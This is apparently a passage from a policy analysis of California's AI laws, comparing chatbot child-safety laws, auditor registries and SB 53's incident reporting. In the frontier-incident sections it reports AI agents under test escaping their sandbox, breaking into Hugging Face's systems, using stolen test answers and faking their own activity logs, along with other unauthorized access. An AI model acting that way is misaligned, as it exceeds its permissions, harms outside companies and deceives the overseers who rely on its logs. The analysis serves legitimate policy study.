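The chatbot laws would help little during a fast-moving cyberattack. SB 53 would be more useful, since it lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). But legislators created that channel before Adam's Law and separately from SB 243. OpenAI has also asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. That duty would cover some near misses, and it is much more like Ortega's scheme than a count of crisis referrals.

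Officials could still learn some general skills from the chatbot reports. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that incident data is most useful when governments can link it to data on how people use a system and then act on what they find. For example, 40,000 referrals would be a much higher rate for a chatbot with a million users than for one with 100 million. An official who has learned to ask a chatbot company how many users it has will probably ask a frontier developer too. Stein and colleagues also note that analyzing such data takes staff time, and SB 243's reporting duty does not provide any.

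### Audits

Audits better support the argument that targeted laws build capacity for larger risks. Adam's Law is the only American law on companion chatbots that requires independent child-safety audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). A U.S. Senate bill from June, the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), would require them nationally.

As of July 2026, California had never enacted a requirement for independent audits of AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several bills that had an audit requirement removed along the way, including SB 53 on frontier models, SB 243 and AB 1064 on chatbots, and SB 503 on health care software. Industry groups reasonably objected that the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent" and that existing ones had no common procedures. Two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September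 2026 are meant to fix this.

AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". They must keep their records for ten years, and they may not audit their own work or a company in which they have a financial interest. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

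SB 813 creates a more expert tier called independent verification organizations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing them. The organizations must show that they can assess an AI system's risks and decide how to measure them.

#### Whether chatbot and frontier audits will share them

On paper, targeted laws will build capacity for larger risks. AB 1405 covers any audit of the controls that an AI company needs "for compliance with state law", and doesn't mention children. Adam's Law also relies on the registry. An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to write professional standards for chatbot auditors, according to a legislative analysis of SB 1119. Now that AB 1405 is law, the applicable version of the audit section omits rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 has them. Legislators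 therefore replaced a scheme for chatbots alone with one that can serve every AI law in the state.

California does not require frontier audits, because SB 53 lost its audit requirement, so the registry may mainly serve child-safety audits at first. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reported that Illinois requires annual audits of frontier developers under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California exempts companies below the same figure from its child-safety audits until 2032. A company like OpenAI will probably need both audits and could hire the same firm for both.

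The firm would use many of the same skills in both audits. Each examines whether a company has followed the rules and whether its internal controls work, so auditors must read documents, interview staff and resist pressure from the client who pays them. But these skills aren't enough to judge whether a model is dangerous. An accountant can confirm that a company ran the test for biological weapons risks that it promised, but would need a biologist to judge whether the test was any good.

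SB 813's verification organizations are meant to have that expertise, but nobody has to hire one. The law gives companies only a modest incentive to do so, by making an audit done to the right standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An early version of the bill, in 2025, would have given civil immunity for harms caused by certified AI models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Immunity would have created plenty of demand for verifiers, but also given companies a reason to look for a lenient one.

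#### Who borrowed from whom

Most of the borrowing on audits went from frontier bills to the chatbot law, the reverse of what the capacity argument predicts. The audit section of Adam's Law closely follows the wording of the Illinois frontier law, including a "detailed assessment" of internal controls and of the senior staff responsible for them. The frontier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had used similar language. The governor's expert panel on AI studied frontier models, and SB 813 carries out one of its recommendations, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author.

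The response to the chatbot deaths may still have helped build capacity for larger risks. Audit requirements for frontier developers had failed twice in California, first in the bill that Newsom vetoed and then in SB 53. Adam's Law then passed with an audit requirement for chatbots. If auditors set up businesses to meet it, a later legislature will find it harder to reject frontier audits by saying that nobody can do them.

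None of this has happened yet, and the plan has weak points. Companies must complete their first child-safety audits by the same day the registry is due to open, so a company that finishes in 2028 could apparently use an unregistered auditor, whom AB 1405's independence rules would not bind. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars this only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work at a frontier developer may not want to write a damning report.

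Cost could be another problem. The state estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1405*. If fees had to cover the full amount and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which would exclude most universities and small nonprofits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws because they would add a California system while national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reported. That concern is fair, although AB 1405 lets auditors follow international standards.

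### Testing powers

In Britain it is illegal to make an indecent image of a child, even to test whether an AI model would produce one. In November 2025, ministers proposed an exception in the Crime and Policing Bill that lets the government authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to try to produce such images under controlled conditions. The testers can also check for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery.

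The exception does not cover catastrophic risks, so a tester could not rely on it when asking a model how to make a nerve agent. But Parliament could take the same approach to those risks by naming a forbidden output, approving certain testers and protecting them from prosecution. Testing for dangerous knowledge can also expose testers to prosecution, since British terrorism law makes it an offense to possess some kinds of information without a reasonable excuse.

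The exception permits tests but does not require developers to submit their models. The children's charity NSPCC said testing should be compulsory. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise relies on companies' agreement to test frontier models. If Parliament ever made child-safety tests compulsory, it would set a useful precedent for the institute.

So far, Britain has developed expertise on the larger risks first and then applied it to the more visible ones. The government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023, mainly because of concern about the most capable models, and in 2025 gave it a criminal misuse team that also works on AI-generated images of child abuse. British officials learned how to test frontier models without the child-abuse provision.

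### Investigators and lawyers

In its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children, make money from keeping users engaged, and enforce age limits. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers from companies without accusing them of breaking the law.

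The FTC's section 6(b) power dates from 1914 and is not limited to children or chatbots. The agency could use it to ask the same companies how they protect their models from theft or test whether the models can help with cyberattacks. It had already used the power on AI companies in January 2024, when it asked about their partnerships with cloud providers. The chatbot inquiry should help FTC staff better understand how several frontier developers test their products, but it gave the agency no new power.

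They may take a long time to use it. The FTC began a similar study of social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029. The FTC is also an odd agency to handle catastrophic risk, because it protects consumers and competition and mostly employs lawyers and economists.

State attorneys general look more promising. In California the same office enforces SB 53 and Adam's Law, so lawyers who learn how OpenAI works from a child-safety audit could later bring a case about its frontier models. Adam's Law lets the attorney general use audit reports "for enforcement purposes" without specifying which law is being enforced. Penalties the attorney general wins under the act go into a special fund for law enforcement, according to GovBuddy, so one large chatbot case could help pay for more staff. But the act appropriates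 no money, and an office can't recruit specialists with money it might not win.

Iowa's count against OpenAI over autonomous agents is still the closest thing to reuse, since the chatbot deaths may well have prompted the state's lawyers to start looking at the company.

### Court precedents

Judge Conway treated a chatbot as a product in a preliminary ruling. The ruling does not bind other courts, but if they follow it, a hospital could use the same rule to sue the developer of an AI agent that shut down the hospital's computers.

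Even a firm precedent would be a weak deterrent to the largest disasters, because a company can lose only what it has. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion in damage, its victims could recover at most a quarter of their losses. Its shareholders would lose no more than if the damage had been $500 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no reason to prevent the other $1.5 trillion. Courts may also blame a terrorist who used the model rather than the company that made it.

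Legislators can also stop a precedent from applying to catastrophic harm, the kind that matters most here. In April 2026 OpenAI supported a state bill that would limit liability for such harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Even if families win a general rule on AI liability in the chatbot cases, a statute could exempt catastrophes from it.

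### Coalitions

Some of the people who work on child safety now also work on broader AI laws. Bauer-Kahan co-wrote Adam's Law and wrote AB 1405, and LegiPlex lists Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, as a coauthor of AB 1405. In June 2026 Bauer-Kahan and McNerney agreed to amend their two audit bills so that the bills would work together, according to *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. Encode, an advocacy group, supported Adam's Law and offered to support SB 813 if legislators amended it.

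OpenAI endorsed Adam's Law and both audit bills on the same day, along with AB 1864, which would require AI models to follow federal screening standards against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. By endorsing the four bills together, OpenAI makes it easier for legislators to treat them as a package.

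It is less clear that the chatbot deaths created these alliances. AB 1405 dates from early 2025, before Adam Raine died. The "recent incidents" Newsom mentioned when he signed the audit laws were probably that summer's frontier-model incidents. Encode had worked on SB 53 before it worked on Adam's Law. Supporters of frontier rules most need parents as allies, because parents have the public's sympathy. The main uncertainty is whether parents will campaign for a law that does nothing specific for children.

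### What happened with drugs

American drug law is a useful test because enough time has passed to see what officials did with their powers. In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections, as a sweet liquid. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and checked the taste and smell but not the safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the liquid contained alcohol.

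In June 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence that any new drug was safe before they sold it, instead of banning the solvent. A company could sell the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin examined how this came about in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). FDA officials and women's organizations had supported a broad bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906. It had been before Congress since 1933 but had stalled, and it did not yet require a review before sale. In Carpenter and Sin's account, the deaths did not dictate the remedy, because they could have been blamed on a single reckless company. FDA officials and their allies persuaded Congress to blame the lack of a review instead.

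The FDA later used its new power against a danger that few people had in mind in 1938. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to accept the evidence of its safety, and she had still not approved it when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. The law that kept it off the American market had been passed because of a poisonous solvent, and this is the kind of reuse that the capacity argument predicts.

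Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it wasn't safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high prices and useless medicines since 1959, and the scandal rescued his failing bill, although most of his measures on prices did not survive. The law did fix one fault that thalidomide had exposed. A company had given the tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials, and the law tightened control of experimental drugs. General powers also have drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman later estimated that the 1962 rules had cut the number of new drugs by more than half.

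An earlier tragedy led to a much narrower law. In 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died after doctors gave them a contaminated treatment for diphtheria. The next year, Congress began requiring licenses for makers of vaccines and similar products but left ordinary drugs alone, so Massengill still needed no license in 1937. A separate part of the government ran the licensing for 70 years before the FDA took it over.

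Three conditions seem to explain why 1938 turned out differently from 1902. An agency responsible for the whole industry investigated the deaths and could explain them to Congress. A broad bill was already pending. The agency also traced the disaster to the lack of a safety review before sale, a gap that applied to every other new drug as well. Two cases can't prove that all three conditions are necessary, but the 1962 law fits the pattern too.

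Adam's Law looks more like the law of 1902. Its requirement to assess risks before release would make sense for almost any AI product, but it covers only harms to children, and companies do the assessments themselves. From 2029, a new chatbot from a large company will need an audit before its public release, but the law doesn't require the chatbot to pass. The United States also has no agency that oversees AI as the FDA oversees drugs.

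Obernolte and Trahan published a broad draft bill in June 2026. It would have a federal center license independent verification organizations, an idea also in SB 813, and require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. If an accident created an opportunity to pass the bill, Congress would have a general remedy ready, and from 2028 it might be able to recruit the first verifiers from California's list.

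## What happened when frontier models caused incidents in 2026

California's legislature passed a bill on accidents with frontier models nearly two years before such an accident made the news. The Assembly approved Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 in August 2024, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). The bill would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the attorney general and to be able to turn off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Mission Local reported that it would also have required yearly outside audits. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical".

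Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He also objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, so it would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He pointed instead to more than a dozen AI bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

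It is reasonable to ask for evidence, but nobody can observe a catastrophe before it happens. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that evidence includes predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. For example, we can know that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without seeing one explode.

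The most relevant historical case that Bommasani and colleagues discuss is the Morris worm. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself beyond his control and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day. Researchers had long known about the weaknesses it exploited. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as more people depended on the network. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should act during early policy windows, before a technology's design is settled.

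The argument would be more convincing if it also covered predicted disasters that never happened. Anyone choosing cases in hindsight can find ignored warnings that turned out to be right, and a government that acted on every plausible warning would pass many useless rules. But this objection matters less for measures that impose little burden. A duty to report accidents requires little work if there are no accidents, and it produces the evidence that Newsom had asked for.

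### What developers have to report

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It has no audits or shutdown requirement, but developers of frontier models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

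- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury. Altering or stealing the weights counts too.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

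Under SB 53, a developer has to report losing control of a model only if someone gets hurt. That condition was added late, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that amendments made after its first vote on the bill were meant to address opponents' concerns.

Developers file short reports that give the date of the incident, a brief description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's open records law.

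New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, as Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The shared definition made it easier for companies to comply in all three states, but it also meant that all three laws would share any gap in it. Legislators in all three states chose the wording before there was a real case to test it on.

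### Why the state did not require a report

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

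Snow did not go through the definition, but it is fairly easy to reconstruct most of the reasoning:

1. Nobody died or suffered an injury, so the categories for stolen weights and loss of control do not apply.
2. The known damage was far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialized.
3. Only the deception category remains, and the office must have thought that the event failed at least one of its conditions.

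Officials may also have paid little attention to the last category. The legislature's background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), left it out when summarizing what developers must report. So did KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which added that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

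Arnold and Llerena, who tested the event against each condition in July, thought the answer was less clear.

| Condition | For a duty to report | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The models bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, without hiding it |
| It did so outside a test designed to elicit this behavior | The test measured hacking skill and was not designed to elicit deception or an attack on a real company | The models were in a test at the time |
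| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | The models carried out a real intrusion without human direction | Nobody was injured, and the financial harm was limited |

After the hearing, in late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a report on the incident with new evidence on the first condition. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. If so, it is hard to argue that they hid nothing from OpenAI. The second condition also favors a duty to report. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, so KQED's reading seems too broad.

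The third condition is the hardest to meet, as Arnold and Llerena say. A break-in at one company is far less serious than 50 deaths. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the ways a model could cause mass harm, and OpenAI's models had just done both on a small scale. The law doesn't define a "material" increase, so a court could decide either way. Snow's answer was defensible on 10 August but looked weaker by the end of the month.

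The office kept its position, telling Mission Local in September that the law was not meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company. That is true, but this incident was the first publicly confirmed case of its kind, as Snow himself had told legislators.

#### Which models count

SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. One threshold she listed was financial, presumably the $500 million in annual revenue that defines a "large" developer. But smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, so the computing threshold matters most for incident reporting.

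After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real organizations. Its witness, Kyla Guru, told the committee that one of those models was not a frontier model and asked whether the threshold should be lower. This supports Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that smaller models can be dangerous too, though the law he signed instead also sorts models by computing power.

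#### Reporting before anyone is sure

Arnold and Llerena's more basic criticism is that developers must investigate an incident before they know whether to report it. It can take months to find out whether a model deceived anyone or whether the danger has grown, yet reports are meant to let officials start investigating. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a security failure, even if nobody is harmed.

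A wider reporting duty would produce more reports than a small office can read, and companies might look less hard for problems they would have to disclose. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic and anonymous reports for lesser events, and minimum testing requirements so that companies cannot use ignorance as an excuse. The testing requirements probably matter more, because Anthropic found its three cases only by searching for them.

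So far, legislators have learned more from voluntary disclosure than from the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all described incidents publicly, and Bauer-Kahan thought their accounts were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would have produced. But companies can choose what to leave out. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reported that OpenAI also limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and that the researchers agreed not to judge its safeguards or its response.

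The state could also have received a warning through a second channel under SB 53. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned anything like the problems the company had noticed in May.

Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law requires a yearly review only of the definitions of a frontier developer and a frontier model, not of the definition of an incident, which is where the law fell short. From January 2027, the office must publish yearly figures on the incident reports it has reviewed. If it keeps to its narrow reading, the first figures could include almost no incidents, even though there were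 dozens in 2026 by the governor's count.

### California's response

Legislators had scheduled the August hearing before news of the breach broke, as Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin remarked when she opened the discussion. The breach drew attention to the hearing and gave legislators a concrete case to discuss. On the same day, Newsom announced a program to help the state's cyber defenders use AI.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models getting around a developer's own security.

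The proposed rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach but little else. It would not have required a developer to look for a model that secretly sabotaged safety research, for example, if no outside company was affected. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, so critics suspected that the company wanted credit for proposing a rule it could easily accept. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode mocked OpenAI's account of its own record but welcomed the request, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

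The request came about ten days before the end of the legislative session. Legislators apparently did not change SB 53's definition, since Newsom's advisers were still recommending wider incident reporting in November. The AI safety bills that passed in those weeks, such as the two on auditors, were already well advanced when OpenAI disclosed the breach.

#### The governor's order

On 18 September, 59 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols and people's apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products. Newsom told state agencies to carry out the new auditor laws faster, and called on a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and explore how to shut down dangerous models. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules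 for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, including the "kill switch".

An executive order of this kind directs state agencies and doesn't require AI companies to do anything. That is why Newsom could sign it without a vote and why it changed little at first.

The resulting report appeared on 18 November. It goes well beyond SB 53, and in some respects beyond SB 1047. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

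- The state would set baseline safety standards, where SB 53 lets companies write their own.
- Independent experts would test models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and keep a verified way to shut down their models.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

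If the state had been able to order a shutdown in July, it probably still would not have prevented the breach. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Officials cannot order a shutdown until they know something is wrong, so wider reporting and independent testing would have been more useful. A shutdown power would matter more if a model kept causing damage and its developer refused to stop it.

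The proposed cap on self-improvement has even less to do with the breach, since nobody has suggested that the models were designing successors. As Kingdon would have predicted, people worried about self-improvement had a proposal when the governor was looking for ideas. A cap would also be difficult to write. If the definition excluded designs approved by a human, a company could avoid the cap by having an employee approve each one, without slowing down much.

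None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. The legislature would have to pass them, and Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign any that pass. Legislators questioned AI executives again in October, and several called for "comprehensive" safeguards, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

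The attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act without a new law. He opened an investigation, issued a subpoena and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The lawsuit is the state's only response that could directly force OpenAI to pay for the breach or change its practices, though a court may take years to decide.

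### Little movement in Congress

Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI after the breach but got little, according to Mission Local. The Next Web reported that 1,134 AI insiders had asked Washington for a way to slow the race between companies. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. He expected the law in early 2027, after a new Congress arrives.

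Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the Californians who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna said regulation would work better at the federal level, and called for an AI safety institute with power over the training method he blamed for the breach. A single national rule would be simpler than many state ones, but that is a weak reason to stop a state law when no federal law is close. Two years after the veto, there was still no comprehensive federal law.

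Senators were still negotiating their draft bill on unsafe models in September, and the dispute over pre-emption made a deal harder to reach. Members then faced an election in November, and any bill not passed by early January expires.

Congress was also considering bills on chatbots and deepfakes, but these are unlikely to have displaced a frontier law, since Congress did not enact the main ones, such as the GUARD Act and the DEFIANCE Act, either. Few bills of any kind became law, so the bottleneck in Congress seems to affect bills on visible and catastrophic risks alike.

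### How the response compares

| | Chatbot deaths (California) | Sexual deepfakes (Congress) | Frontier-model incidents (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | SB 243 about a year after the Garcia lawsuit; Adam's Law about a year after the Raine lawsuit | TAKE IT DOWN Act 19 months after a classmate targeted Elliston Berry | Executive order after 59 days; no new duties for developers after four and a half months |
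| Victims | Teenagers whose parents campaigned | Schoolgirls and celebrities | Companies; no known injuries |
| Opposition | Industry groups, some of which later gave their support | Free speech groups, but almost no legislators | OpenAI sought a narrow change; no vote yet on the wider proposals |
| Ready drafts | SB 243 was pending when Adam Raine died | Related bills dated from 2019 | Old ideas from SB 1047; auditor bills close to passing |
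| Binding force | Private lawsuits, later also penalties and audits | Prison terms, fines and a 48-hour removal deadline | Orders to state agencies, recommendations and a pending lawsuit |

It is too early to judge California's response to the frontier incidents by whether a law passed. Four and a half months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, SB 243 was still a bill. Newsom's executive order came sooner after OpenAI's disclosure than any law came after a chatbot death. The timing of the legislative session explains much of the difference. The Raines sued when SB 243 was about to get its final votes, while OpenAI disclosed the breach with about six weeks left in the session and no change to SB 53 close to passing.

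The Hugging Face breach drew hearings, an executive order and a lawsuit even though it hurt no one. Research on attention might suggest that an injured person would matter more, but Birkland's definition of a focusing event does not require one. The companies involved also confirmed what had happened, so nobody had to prove that an AI model had caused the break-in. Chatbot companies have not given such confirmation in the suicide cases.

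But it may be harder to keep up the pressure. Clement Delangue, chief executive of the victim, Hugging Face, called on 3 August for mandatory disclosure of such hacks. A technology executive is a credible witness on computer security, but is unlikely to move voters the way a bereaved parent can. If there are no further serious incidents, legislators may find it easy to drop the November proposals.

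Opposition is also hard to compare, because companies have not yet had to fight a proposal that would cost them much. OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor its models, but it may react differently to a bill that lets California stop it from training one. Chatbot companies accepted SB 243 after legislators weakened it, and Newsom vetoed the stricter AB 1064. A mild bill on incident reporting therefore probably has a better chance in 2027 than the full set of proposals.

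#### If Newsom had signed SB 1047

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and told Mission Local, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong". A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have advanced state AI policy by about two years.

They are right that the danger was real, but the bill may not have prevented the breach. Auditors might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, or asked about the irregular activity the company noticed in May. They might also have approved its written procedures and missed both. Being able to turn off a model would have helped only once somebody noticed what it was doing. The better argument for SB 1047 is that it would have given California experienced auditors by 2026. The state's registry of auditors is now due to open in 2029, unless agencies can speed it up.

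### Whether child-safety laws made a difference

There is little sign that the chatbot and deepfake laws helped California respond to the breach. The state's cybersecurity center, which has coordinated with federal agencies and briefed developers on their duties, dates from 2018, and the portal for incident reports comes from SB 53. The chatbot laws had not yet provided information or staff that officials could use. SB 243's annual reports do not start until July 2027, and Adam's Law will produce no audits before its main duties take effect that month.

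Some of the same people worked on child safety and responded to the frontier model incidents. Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote Adam's Law, pressed Snow on SB 53's thresholds. Bonta's office raised concerns with OpenAI about children in 2025, a year before it sued over the hack. Their earlier work may have made them quicker or better informed, but that is conjecture. Bauer-Kahan would have known SB 53 anyway, because her committee had examined it.

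In his executive order, Newsom listed the child-safety laws with SB 53 and others as proof that "innovation and economic growth are fully compatible with appropriate guardrails". This slightly supports the view that early laws make later ones easier, because a governor who has signed many AI rules without driving companies away can more easily defend another. But the order would probably have looked much the same without that sentence.

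The best evidence that visible harms hindered regulation of catastrophic risk comes from 2024. In his veto message, Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with the bills he had signed on "specific, known risks", and JURIST notes that three of them concerned election-related content. He could cite those laws while rejecting a bill on catastrophic risk. They may not have changed his decision, since he had other objections and faced heavy lobbying. They were also not child-safety laws, and the first chatbot lawsuit came a few weeks later.

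There is no similar evidence for 2026. Legislators amended Adam's Law on 28 August, a week after OpenAI asked them to strengthen SB 53, so timing alone did not rule out late changes. However, they had negotiated Adam's Law for months, while OpenAI's request was new. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom signed 13 bills on protecting children from technology on 10 September. He issued his order on frontier AI eight days later, which suggests he did not think those bills had done enough for AI safety.

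The chatbot bill may also have weakened SB 53 in 2025. Late changes to SB 53 that year included the injury condition that kept the Hugging Face breach out of the loss-of-control category, but nobody has produced a draft, email or interview linking that condition to the chatbot bill.
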